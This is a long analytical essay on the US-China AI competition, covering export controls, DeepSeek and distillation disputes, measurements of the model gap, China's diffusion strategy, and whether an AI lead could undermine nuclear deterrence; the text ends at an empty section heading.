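Amodei thought people had misread the costs. Kowatek's *Anthropic’s CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working* quotes him as saying that DeepSeek had made a model close to the performance of "U.S. models 7-10 months older". He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year for everyone. At that rate, matching a model from seven to ten months earlier should cost between a third and a little under half as much as the original, without any special Chinese breakthrough.

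He explained R1 separately, saying that training models to reason was new, that nobody had yet spent much on it, and that a small amount of training brought large gains. Several companies could therefore make good reasoning models at this "crossover point", but he predicted that this would "rapidly cease to be true" as spending rose, according to PYMNTS.

The prediction looks premature. In July 2026, a year and a half later, the Chinese company Moonshot released a reasoning model, Kimi K3, that beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models at one kind of coding. But the pressure Amodei described may have taken longer to build. Qi points out that training an AI agent means letting it repeatedly attempt long tasks in simulated software environments, which uses far more computing power than checking the answer to a mathematics problem. A company can save money on the design of its model and still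 run short of computing power at this stage.

Amodei's larger argument was that export controls might decide whether China had AI smarter than nearly all people at nearly everything, because he expected such AI to require millions of chips. If only the United States and its allies had it, their lead might be temporary, but he thought they could make it last by using AI to build better AI. DeepSeek's success in 2025 could not show whether a lead could last in this way, because AI was not yet doing much of the research.

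### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

Anthropic developed the case in *2028* (May 2026), which describes two possible worlds in that year. In the one Anthropic prefers, Washington has closed the gaps in its export controls and American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, Chinese companies are only a few months behind, and the Chinese state adopts AI in its economy and armed forces faster than democracies do.

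The argument depends on chips. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites an estimate from another study that, with tighter restrictions, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Anthropic denies that clever engineering can make up for this. It argues that researchers need chips to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so the side with more chips should also end up with the better algorithms.

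DeepSeek's papers fit this account. Its engineers tried R1's training method on a smaller model before using it on V3, and the widely cited $5.576 million cost of training V3 leaves out a series of such experiments. Clever ideas reduced the cost of the final run, but the engineers needed chips to find out which ideas worked.

Anthropic credits Chinese companies with talent but otherwise attributes how close they are to American ones to loopholes. American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models in data centres in Southeast Asia, where the rules on chip sales do not stop them from renting chips. Anthropic also says that Chinese companies copy American models through distillation.

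*Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a response in the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI, accuses the company of holding unquestioned beliefs and being unwilling to consider evidence against them. The criticism has some force. If Chinese companies fall behind, Anthropic can say that the controls are working, and if they keep up, it can blame the loopholes. The theory is testable only if it predicts that closing the loopholes will make Chinese models fall noticeably further behind. The United States has begun to close some of them, so an answer may come fairly soon.

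Anthropic also claims less than the third step requires. In its paper, it rejects the word "race" because there is no finish line after which one side has won for good. Yet in the future it prefers, the lead attracts allies and talent, which extend the lead, which attracts more of both. The same side could therefore stay ahead indefinitely.

### The quarrel over distillation

Distillation is an ordinary technique, and DeepSeek used it openly on its own models. Guo and colleagues collected about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from R1's training, and used them to train smaller models made by Alibaba and Meta, which then reasoned much better. The dispute is about Chinese companies distilling American models without permission.

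DeepSeek has admitted only that V3 learned from ordinary web pages and e-books, and that some of the pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models. V3 may therefore have picked up some of OpenAI's abilities indirectly, but its engineers say they did not deliberately add such material in the final phase of pretraining. Most companies that collect text from the web have the same problem.

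The later accusations are much more serious. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that people connected with DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had held more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 accounts, and in September it reported a larger campaign. Qi recounts both reports but notes that they are Anthropic's own findings and that the Chinese companies have not confirmed all the details. The reported scale is large enough to matter, since 16 million exchanges are 20 times the number of examples DeepSeek used to transform its smaller models. But the three companies shared those exchanges, and how much they helped depends on what they contained.

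Some of the more persuasive evidence comes from Chinese sources, though it doesn't prove what any particular company did. Anthropic cites a former ByteDance researcher who said that Chinese laboratories use distillation as a shortcut to avoid building their own supply of training data. It also cites an article in a state-owned outlet that called distillation a "back door" on which the laboratories' business depends.

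China's Foreign Ministry answered the American accusations in April 2026, and its Commerce Ministry did so in July. Party media then made countercharges, China Daily in August and Zhong Sheng in September.

If Americans are right that Chinese companies owe much of their progress to distillation, then selling access to a model helps competitors catch up, which is roughly what Beijing has been saying. But the leading country could then prevent much of this by selling less or watching its customers more closely. If the Chinese companies did most of the work themselves, cutting them off will make little difference. Beijing's strongest argument, that others will catch up whatever Washington does, therefore depends on its companies having done most of the work themselves.

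Distillation is also limited as a way to take the lead, because a student model can learn only from a teacher model that already exists, so it normally comes later. Getting ahead requires the kind of training that produced R1, in which a model improves by trying problems and checking the results, and that again takes chips.

### How far behind is China?

News coverage has conflicted on whether China has caught up with the United States in AI. In July 2026, Axios responded to the release of Kimi K3 with *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). By the end of November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned of a gap of up to nine months.

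Part of the difficulty is that people measure the gap in two ways. One is the difference in test scores. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's finding that Chinese models trailed US models by 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3%, the lowest on record.

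The gap between the best American and Chinese models then seemed to grow sharply, because the testing company Artificial Analysis had replaced its tests with harder ones at the end of October. In early December the company gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon 62 each. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, which is 28% below the leader, and came twelfth, according to Qi. The same model had ranked fourth on the old tests.

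A percentage gap between scores depends heavily on how hard the test is. Two students who score 97 and 94 on an easy exam may score 65 and 47 on a difficult one, and neither pair of scores shows how long the weaker student would need to catch up. The useful measure of whether a lead can last is how many months pass before a Chinese model can do what the best American model did.

By that measure the gap has been fairly steady. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have been seven months behind on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. A nine-month gap would be longer than average, but well within that range.

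The gap varies widely around the average, depending on the task. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 sets of tests, found that open models were four to six months behind on those with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with secret ones. A likely reason is that questions on the web end up in training data, by accident or on purpose. Not all open models are Chinese, but most of China's best models have been open, so headline scores have probably overstated their abilities. Artificial Analysis's new version contains more secret questions, along with real software engineering and scientific research, and Qi considers it the fairer test even though it makes his own country look worse.

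The gap between Chinese and American models can be wide in work with military uses, such as cybersecurity. A week after the excitement over Kimi K3, the British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They gave the model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome and asked it to write attacks. It never gained full control of the program, while the best American models did so in about 20 of the 41 cases. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5.

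However, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while GLM-5.2, the best open model a month earlier, had reached only step 11 on average. Chinese models were clearly behind in July, but they were improving quickly. The American models in the comparison had their safeguards switched off, so the results reflect the models' underlying capabilities rather than what customers could do with them.

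All these measurements depend on access to the models. A company may use a stronger model internally for months before selling it, and Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. If the leading companies keep more of their best work to themselves, outsiders' measurements will become a less reliable guide to how far ahead those companies are.

### Lag and conversion time

Qi worries that the lag between Chinese and American models, which has been steady, may start to grow. Each improvement in American models used to help Chinese companies keep up, partly by giving them a better model to learn from. American companies are now trying to stop unauthorised distillation while using their own best models to develop the next ones. Qi fears that less knowledge will reach Chinese companies and more will feed back into the leader's own research, which could make American models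 improve faster than Chinese ones. He says there is not yet enough evidence that this has happened, and none that America would stay ahead for good.

A lead is decisive only if its holder can make it irreversible before the follower catches up. Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese AI is six months behind American AI. Suppose also that once the United States has AGI, it needs two years to design, build and deploy new weapons and defences that give it a position no rival can undo. Six months is roughly the measured lag, but the two-year figure is invented.

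China would then have AGI of its own for the last 18 months of that effort. It would still be behind, but it could use its AGI to copy the American systems or to find ways round them. The DeepSeek argument holds in this case unless attack is so much easier than defence that 18 months' warning is useless.

Now suppose that AGI takes over the research and makes a year's progress each month, and that the rest of the American effort speeds up as much. The two years' work then takes two months. China, still progressing at the ordinary rate, reaches AGI six months after the United States, as before. By then the United States has made six years' worth of progress and has been finished with the two years' work for four months. Even if China followed in four months, as DeepSeek did with OpenAI, it would be two months too late.

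The result is sensitive to two further assumptions, as the last two rows of this table show.

| Illustrative case | China catches up after | Conversion takes | Is the lead decisive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress at the ordinary rate | 6 months | 24 months | No |
| All American work 12 times faster | 6 months | 2 months | It may be |
| 12 times faster, except for 12 months of building that nobody can hurry | 6 months | 13 months | No |
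| All work 12 times faster on both sides | 2 weeks | 2 months | No |

Some of the work would probably be hard to speed up, because factories take time to build, weapons need testing, and soldiers have to learn to use them. With research 12 times as fast, the United States could finish within six months only if such work made up no more than about four of the original 24 months. Even if research took no time at all, such work could take no more than six months.

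The last row shows what would happen if China could use equally good AI for its own research from the start, whether it distilled, stole or downloaded that AI. China would then make up six months of ordinary progress in two weeks. The spread of models would matter more than ever in an intelligence explosion, but a company whose AI could do its research would have less reason to sell that AI to anyone.

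METR, an American group that tests AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, probably mainly because AI was doing more of the research. It based the estimate on the company's internal data and interviews with its researchers. Qi, who reports the estimate, stresses that it is quite uncertain.

In the example, a speed-up of 1.9 would cut the conversion time from 24 months to just under 13, still more than twice the six-month lag. The United States would need a speed-up of more than four to finish in time. A longer lag would lower that requirement. If American companies were 13 months ahead, near the bottom of the range that Anthropic hopes for, a speed-up of 1.9 would be just enough. Export controls and self-improving AI would therefore each make the other more dangerous to China.

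The two-year conversion time is the least certain number here. Nobody has turned a lead in AI into lasting dominance over another great power, so there is no past case to use in estimating how long it would take or whether it is possible.

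## The argument that wide use matters more than arriving first

Dominance would require wealth as well as weapons, and an AI model makes a country richer only when people use it. A bank has to connect the model to its records, a factory has to buy machines that the model can control, and somebody has to check the results. Many Chinese officials and scholars think this slow spread of the technology, known as diffusion, will decide the contest. If they are right, a lead in models does not by itself produce economic power, and the economic half of the fourth step fails.

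A follower could gain more from AI than the leader by using it more widely. Suppose a country's gain equals the quality of its models multiplied by the share of its economy that uses them. A leader whose models score 100 and reach 40% of its economy gains 40, while a follower whose models score 80 and reach 60% gains 48. This calculation assumes that a slightly worse model is only slightly less useful, which is roughly true for translation or checking car parts for scratches. The assumption is false if the better model can do something the other cannot.

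### AI Plus and the theory behind it

China's cabinet published the AI Plus policy in August 2025 (State Council, 2025). It covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The policy calls for the "penetration rate" of smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. By 2035, China should have fully entered what the policy calls the intelligent economy and smart society.

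The targets are easier to meet than they sound. They don't specify whether 70% refers to people, companies or machines. AI-enabled phones and computers count as smart devices, so much of the increase could come from people replacing their old phones.

The state planning agency gives priority to mining, work at heights and disaster response, according to a 1 December article in *China Focus* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua. China has set up more than 30 pilot bases, where companies try out AI for a particular industry before others adopt it. One in Jinan, for industrial software, will run 20 demonstration projects. The January 2026 plan for manufacturing, translated by CSET as *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, promises to select 1,000 benchmark companies. Local governments also spend their own money. The city of Liuzhou, for example, invested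 200 million yuan (about $28 million) in the robot maker UBTECH to bring it into the local car industry's supply chains, according to Harvard D3, a research institute.

CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* describes the economic theory that models built for particular industries will bring returns sooner than frontier models. Cheap models should also win customers in developing countries, and the early gains could help pay for better models and more computing power. Wide use also brings experience. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told Fortune (2026) that Chinese users are "basically acting as real-time testers at scale". Even the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI, has published a version of the theory. Its staff paper *Two Loops* (2026) argues that open models let Chinese factories and logistics companies adopt AI cheaply,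 and that this adoption and China's manufacturing strength reinforce each other.

Jeffrey Ding, the American political scientist who writes ChinAI, has made the best-known scholarly case for diffusion. In *China vs. USA* (2026), a repost of a newspaper interview, he argues that general-purpose technologies change the balance of power as they spread, and that a "diffusion marathon" lasting decades will settle the contest over AI. But he told The Wire China that the United States is better at diffusion than China. His *China's AI Implementation Gap* cites China's limited adoption of earlier information technologies, regulatory obstacles and a shortage of skills. Even if diffusion does decide the contest, a Chinese strategist could therefore be wrong to think China is winning.

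### Lu Chuanying's two roads

Lu (2026), who had surveyed American policy with Cai Yue the year before, contrasts an American "model-centric path" with a Chinese "general-purpose infrastructure path" in *A Comparative Study of the Divergent Paths to Artificial General Intelligence*. The essay appeared in English on China-US Focus in June. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a Tsinghua University collection, includes it alongside pieces on cooperation. Lu was therefore writing at least partly for foreign readers.

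On the American road, AGI is the final goal. The government provides strategy, research money and safety rules, while a handful of companies concentrate chips and talent on making models better. Lu thinks this approach is good at producing breakthroughs and lets the leader set global standards. But companies that have all taken one technical route may find it hard to switch if it stops working, and putting computing power and data in so few hands creates ethical and security problems.

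On the Chinese path, the state builds AGI into the whole economy as a basic capability. It links computing centres, opens up places to apply AI and leaves room for several technical approaches. Lu considers this path more stable and easier to control. Its risks are the growing difficulty of coordinating everyone and uncertainty about when breakthroughs will come. He declines to say which path is better.

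The uncertainty about when breakthroughs will come matters more than Lu allows. A country can accept that uncertainty only if coming second is tolerable, and he does not discuss what happens if it isn't. He also writes that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI, but the five-year plan of March 2026 calls for exploring routes to 通用人工智能 (AGI). He may have written the essay before the plan appeared, since the latest Chinese policy he mentions dates from January.

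The two countries' strategies differ less in practice than in theory. *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (Zhou, 2026) summarises a RAND study of AI developers in both countries. Only about a fifth of the developers in each country make foundation models, the general models on which others build. Most companies in both countries make products for particular tasks and industries. The transformer, the network design behind most language models, also predominates in both, so Chinese companies do not seem to be exploring many more technical approaches than American ones. However, RAND found that American companies were more concentrated in software, health care, scientific research and cybersecurity, and Chinese companies in robotics, self-driving vehicles, manufacturing, transport and energy.

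### Di Dongsheng's bubble

Di Dongsheng is much more willing to predict how the contest will go. He is deputy dean of international studies at Renmin University in Beijing and often talks to officials at the planning agency and several ministries. In *China's AI Strategy*, a translation of an essay from September 2025, he likens the American pursuit of AGI to a Daoist's quest for immortality, and Chinese AI to an experienced craftsman who keeps improving at his trade.

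Di thinks AI may get ever closer to the "singularity" without reaching it. He writes that most well-known AI companies other than Nvidia are unlikely to profit from AI, so their investors are paying for a breakthrough that may never come. He compares the boom to the internet bubble of the late 1990s and expects hysteria, then a crash, between 2026 and 2030. He considers Chinese companies sturdier because, he says, they rely on revenue from customers.

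Di's plan for winning focuses on the more than six billion people who live outside China and the United States. He argues that data and cash flow may be decisive in the end, so the AI that these people use and pay for will improve faster. He wants Beijing to use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to spread Chinese AI to as many countries as possible, at a loss if necessary. The exports would include driverless cars, surgical robots and even military systems. Free open models would win over foreign developers and make an American monopoly harder. Di compares the plan to Mao's strategy of surrounding the cities from the countryside.

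His own comparison suggests that a crash might not change who wins. The NASDAQ share index fell by more than 70% after the internet bubble burst, but American companies still came to dominate the internet in most of the world outside China. Competition in China also reduces profits. Total profits in the electric-vehicle industry fell by a third between 2017 and 2024, according to CSIS. The Wire China reported that in February 2026 China's market regulator told Alibaba, Tencent and other companies to regulate their promotions after expensive giveaways to attract AI users.

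The plan for third countries also has a gap, because a company that downloads an open model and runs it on its own computers pays China nothing and sends no data back. China gets data only from people who use services that Chinese companies run, such as DeepSeek's chatbot. EMARKETER's *DeepSeek is reshaping AI adoption in the developing world* cites Microsoft's estimates that at the end of 2025 DeepSeek had 56% of the market in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and about 43% in Russia. The main American chatbots are not officially on sale in those countries, so DeepSeek did not have to beat them. DeepSeek's gains in Ethiopia, Uganda and other parts of Africa are closer to what Di has in mind, but they bring in data and little money because the chatbot has no subscription fee.

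### Huang Ping: from 1 to 10

Huang Ping teaches public policy at the Shenzhen campus of the Chinese University of Hong Kong. In *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*, first published in Chinese in September 2025, he calls AI "by no means an ordinary technology". He expects that whoever first seizes the commanding heights may write the rules of the world economy, as Britain did with steam and America with the internet. This is close to the American argument. But his examples don't show whether inventing a technology matters more than using it, because Britain and America did both.

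Huang then concedes that China is weak at making original breakthroughs, which he calls going "from 0 to 1", and strong at improving a technology and selling it on a huge scale, which he calls going "from 1 to 10". He borrows an explanation from Wu Guosheng, a philosopher of science at Tsinghua, who thinks Chinese tradition prized useful learning above knowledge for its own sake. That is a sweeping claim, and Huang's fieldwork is better evidence. His team spent two years visiting research institutes and companies in southern and eastern China, where people rated the country's technology well below what the public believed. China's strengths are its market and its supply chains. Huang writes that a company around Shenzhen and Guangzhou can find everything from raw materials to sales within 100 kilometres.

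He concludes that for China "not losing" would count as winning. He thinks it should keep up with the United States in the most urgent technologies and avoid overspending on basic research, where some applied projects have taken large sums and produced only papers. The state should become a big customer for AI, through hospitals, schools, transport and state-owned companies, and let businesses choose the technology. He also wants China to stay open to foreign partners and not pursue complete self-reliance. The State Council evidently agrees with only part of this. In AI Plus, published three weeks before his article, it called for faster "from zero to one" discoveries as well as new AI chips and very large computing clusters.

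Huang's strategy depends on China getting the 1 from somewhere. He says basic research cannot be sealed off, but that would be less true if AI did the research inside one company. And if the race is a knockout game, as some other Chinese analysts believe, "not losing" is harder than it sounds, because China would have to stay close behind the leader at every stage.

### Who uses AI more?

If wide use of AI brings power, it matters which country is ahead. CSIS compared three surveys and found no clear Chinese lead. Two other comparisons come from China Innovation Watch's newsletter *China Gen-AI Market Insights April 2026* (2026) and from the German consultancy MHP's 2026 survey of more than 1,200 industrial companies, reported by TechNode Global.

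| Measure | China | United States | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working-age people using generative AI, 2025 (Microsoft) | 15.4% | 26.3% | CSIS |
| People using generative AI, late 2025 (different surveys) | 42.8% of the whole population | 54.6% of working-age adults | China Innovation Watch |
| Organisations using generative AI, 2024 (SAS and Coleman Parkes) | 83% | 65% | CSIS |
| AI use, 2025 (McKinsey) | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) | CSIS |
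| Industrial digitalisation, 2026 (MHP) | 72% | 69% | TechNode Global |
| Factory robots, 2024 | 2,027,200 | 393,700 | CSIS |

Microsoft's figure implies about 150 million Chinese users in 2025. The official count rose from about 249 million at the end of 2024 to 602 million at the end of 2025, and to an estimated 700 million by June 2026, according to Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026). Microsoft uses data from its own products and adjusts for other devices, so it may miss many people who use Chinese apps on their phones.

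The second row of the table makes China look further behind than it is, because the Chinese percentage is a share of the whole population, including babies and pensioners. Microsoft's figures imply that China has about 977 million people of working age. If all 602 million users belonged to that group, the Chinese share would be 62%. Some don't, so the true share is lower, perhaps close to the American one.

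The share of people who use AI is a poor guide to national power. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) ranked the United Arab Emirates first, with 70.1% of working-age people using AI, and Singapore second. The United States ranked 21st, with 31.3%, and China was outside the top 25.

Company surveys vary even more. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), reports that about 18% of American companies had adopted AI by the end of 2025, but that 78% of the labour force worked at companies that had. Both can be true because large companies adopt AI sooner and employ more people. A KPMG survey found AI agents in the technology departments of 81% of Chinese companies and 69% of companies worldwide, according to a 4 December article in Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). The gap between that 81% and America's 18% comes almost entirely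 from asking different companies a different question, so it does not show that China has an enormous lead.

Official Chinese figures need particular care. The planning agency says that AI's penetration of key industries has passed 80%, but Xinhua does not explain what counts as penetration. In August 2025, with a third of the year left, the agency also cited an estimate that penetration among industrial companies had jumped from 9.6% in 2024 to 47.5% in 2025. China Innovation Watch says the jump "warrants scrutiny". Officials have reason to count generously because local governments compete to beat national targets. Chongqing's government, for example, promised 70% penetration of smart devices and agents by 2026, a year ahead of the national target, and 80% by 2027.

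China's clearest lead is in robots. It has five times as many in its factories as the United States, though only about a quarter more per person. It also generates more than twice as much electricity. American companies are stronger in cloud computing, which makes it easier to install and update AI, and CSIS notes that Chinese businesses have been slow to adopt it. On this evidence, China is ahead in automating factories, but in most other uses the two countries may be roughly level, or the United States may be slightly ahead.

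### Strategy or shortage of chips?

The Chinese preference for diffusion is older than the US export controls on advanced chips, so it cannot have begun because China lacked the chips to compete on models. Lu traces it to the national AI plan of 2017, five years before the controls. Huang traces it to the years after 2012, when Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent relied on Nvidia's chips and quickly used AI to recommend products to shoppers and check financial risks.

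The shortage has probably made the argument more attractive. But Di plainly thinks chips matter, since he calls computing power the main focus of current competition and expects China to counterattack in chips within five years. The government is also adding computing power quickly. Wang (2026) reports in *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* that China's AI computing capacity grew by 177% in the year to June 2026, and that the first cluster of 100,000 entirely Chinese-made chips had entered service.

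A focus on diffusion is also a poor excuse for lacking chips, because serving hundreds of millions of users and running agents for hours at a time takes a great deal of computing. The United States had three-quarters of the world's computing capacity in early 2026, according to The Wire China, which called the lack of hardware a major challenge for Chinese AI. The same article attributed China's low adoption mainly to weak demand, because plenty of good products were available but people had not taken them up. Weak demand gives a government a reason for a policy like AI Plus, whatever it believes about AGI.

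How Beijing uses its chips as they become less scarce will be better evidence of its priorities than anything Chinese scholars write. If it uses most of the new chips to train frontier models, then its emphasis on wide use was partly a response to the shortage.

### If AI could do the deploying

All three scholars treat AI largely as a tool that people have to put to use, and doing so is slow. Electricity, for example, transformed factories only after their owners had rebuilt them around electric motors, which took decades.

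AGI could do much of this work itself. An AI that matched a good engineer could study a factory's records, write the software to connect its machines and train the staff, so adopting it would be more like hiring someone than rewiring a building. Di describes an early example, a company he visited whose automated laboratories run and improve experiments round the clock, on problems that he says would take a team of ten PhDs more than a decade. He also predicts that robots will build and repair other robots. If he is right, AI will need few people to help it spread, and the patient, craftsman-like approach he describes will start to resemble the American idea of a singularity.

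A leader with AI of this kind could benefit from both its greater capability and its wider use. In the earlier example, if the leader's AI raised its own use from 40% to 60% of the economy, the leader would gain 60, while the follower would still gain 48. The example also leaves out any discoveries that only the leader's AI could make.

AI adoption in software has already been very fast. Microsoft reports that GitHub, the main site where programmers share code, recorded 83,000 code changes involving AI agents in May 2025 and 2.3 million in March 2026, a 28-fold rise in ten months. Xinhua reports a survey in which about 60% of the Chinese companies surveyed used "digital employees" to some degree, and 13.4% included them in their official headcount and set them performance targets.

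AI is easiest to adopt in software, because the work is already in files that it can read and test. A mine needs new machinery, and a hospital needs permission and someone to take responsibility when things go wrong. Companies have been slow to set even simple rules. In the Chinese survey, 51.3% had vague rules, or none, about who owns what AI produces. A research system could greatly shorten the engineering, but it could do much less to shorten the arguments between managers, lawyers and regulators.

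Even very fast growth would also take time to make a country dominant. Suppose AI raised American growth to 10% a year while China's stayed at 4%. After five years, the American economy would have grown by about a third relative to China's. That would change world politics, but China would still have a huge economy and armed forces. To dominate economically within a year or two, the leader would have to multiply its output, which would mean building robots, power stations and factories faster than any country ever has.

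China is better placed than any other country to build technologies such as robots, so it matters greatly how soon it gets AI that can do research. If it is seven months behind, about the current average lag, its factories could be producing robots while American companies are still looking for somewhere to make them. But a five-year lag may be too long for China's skill at scaling up existing inventions to make up for.

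## Whether an AI lead could overturn nuclear deterrence

China would still have nuclear weapons however rich AI made the United States. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026 that a contest between nuclear powers depends less on which is stronger than on which cares more about the outcome and will run a greater risk of nuclear war. He noted that the American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's, and that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times the economic output of North Korea. Yet the United States has had little success in making Russia or North Korea give up anything they consider vital.

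The military half of the fourth step therefore requires AI to take away a rival's second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. Wealth has not done this. China depends heavily on this capability because it has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and so plans to fire only the weapons that survive an attack.

Some Americans think AI could overturn nuclear deterrence. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang imagine a "transparent ocean" in which submarines cannot hide, AI that pinpoints every mobile launcher, and a shield that stops any surviving missiles. A country with all three would have a "strategic monopoly", and its rivals would be at its mercy.

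### How AI might disarm a nuclear power

An attacker could destroy the other side's weapons before launch, stop the launch order from reaching them, or shoot down any missiles that were launched.

China carries some of its missiles on large trucks, which can hide in tunnels or under bridges and move at night or under cloud cover. Winter-Levy thinks AI is well suited to finding them. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and China shows off its launchers in parades, so engineers have pictures they can use to train software to recognise them. The software would only need to narrow the search area enough for a few nuclear warheads to cover it. But the defender has cheap countermeasures, such as netting over roads, decoy trucks and faster driving.

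Submarines are harder to find. Radar hardly works through seawater, the ocean distorts sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could combine data from sonar, magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls, and satellite radar that searches for faint wakes. Underwater drones could then follow the submarine. But covering even part of the ocean would take a huge number of drones, and the defender could confuse them by playing submarine recordings underwater. Chinese submarines usually stay fairly close to home, which gives an attacker less water to search but also lets China guard the area. Winter-Levy cited a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

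Missile defence has to find, track and hit objects travelling at 20 times the speed of sound within about half an hour. AI could help tell warheads from decoys and design lighter interceptors. However, a country that knows the United States is watching its missile tests can alter them so that the AI is trained on misleading data. According to Winter-Levy, Washington is discussing a system that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but could not stop Russia's.

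Finally, AI could help hackers break into the networks that carry launch orders. Lalwani and Winter-Levy are least certain about this method. Such an attack might delay retaliation while other attacks went on, but nobody can rehearse it on the real network without risking discovery. Even destroying the chain of command may not prevent retaliation. British submarines, for example, carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may tell the captain to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed.

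These methods would be much more dangerous together. In the table, a hypothetical country has 300 single-warhead missiles, and an attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each one.

| Chance of destroying each missile before launch | Chance of shooting down each survivor | Average number that arrive | Chance that none arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 30 | Almost zero |
| 99% | 0% | 3 | 5% |
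| 99% | 90% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.03 | 97% |

A missile shield that would fail against a full attack could therefore work fairly well against the few missiles that survived a first strike. Even so, an attacker in the third row has a one-in-four chance of being hit at least once. In practice the failures would cluster, because one missed submarine carries several missiles, and a decoy that gets past the software once may get past it everywhere. If the average failure rates stay the same, clustering raises the chance that no missile gets through, but it also makes any failure far worse.

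Strategists disagree about how much the first two rows matter. Most academic theorists think that three warheads, let alone 30, would deter any sane government. Supporters of "damage limitation" think losing 20 cities is much worse than losing two. Damage limitation has long been American policy, so Chinese planners have to take this view seriously.

### Crisis stability and arms-race stability

Chinese security scholars were writing about this danger before the American debate over AGI reached the cabinet. In *美国军事战略的人工智能化趋势及其影响*, Liu Shengxiang and Li Zhihao (2024) warned that military AI might fundamentally break the nuclear "balance of terror". They also called competition in new technology "winner takes all", which is close to the American argument. But their main reason for thinking deterrence might fail, that nobody could trace a surprise attack by autonomous weapons, is weak. An attacker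 might be able to deny a small act of sabotage, but if somebody destroyed most of China's nuclear forces in an hour, Beijing could guess who was responsible without forensic evidence.

A year later the same journal, Global Review, published a more careful analysis by Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025). *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* uses the distinction in Cold War theory between crisis stability and arms-race stability. Crisis stability is high when neither side would gain much by striking first. Arms-race stability is high when one side can improve its forces without prompting the other to build more. A new weapon can damage either kind without much affecting the other.

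Ding Yi and Jiang fear that AI-assisted surveillance will make China's missile bases and submarines easier to find and destroy while American missile defences improve. They expect this combination to weaken crisis stability by making an American first strike more tempting. They cite work by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green on stealth drones that secretly drop sensors, and on software that combines the sensor data into maps of where mobile missiles go. This evidence is directly relevant to whether Chinese launchers can hide. Their other examples, an AI-piloted fighter and an unmanned tanker aircraft, improve an air force but do little to help it find submarines. None of the examples shows that the United States could find all of China's missiles and submarines at once.

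They also warn that commanders under pressure may come to rely on AI for advice, a danger that would exist even if no country could disarm another. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, with American military support, cut one decision process from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds. Operators of Lavender, an AI system that Israel used to choose targets in Gaza, said they did little more than approve its choices. AI advice would be particularly risky in a nuclear crisis, because there is very little relevant data to train on and an enemy could feed the system false signals. Even if a person kept the final say, as Xi and Joe Biden agreed in 2024, that person could still approve whatever the AI recommended.

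AI weakens arms-race stability because it is hard to inspect. Inspectors can count missile silos, but military software can run in an ordinary data centre and change within weeks. Private companies also develop much of the technology and want to sell it widely. Ding Yi and Jiang expect China to respond to American advances by making its nuclear forces more mobile and better hidden, and they accept that this could lead to an arms-race spiral.

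They nevertheless advise China to build up its own military AI, with better chips, algorithms and early-warning systems. They also want Beijing to promote international rules, including human control of nuclear weapons and an end to launching on warning, which means firing before the enemy's missiles have landed. They suggest that China and the United States notify each other before sensitive military activities and promise not to attack the AI in each other's nuclear systems.

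Ding Yi and Jiang say that AI in China's warning and command systems would give leaders more time and reduce mistakes, but that AI in American command systems makes mistakes more likely. These two parts of their advice are hard to reconcile. Better warning can give leaders more minutes to decide, and relying on automated advice can waste that time, but there is no reason to expect only the benefit in China and only the harm in America.

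### "Use it or lose it"

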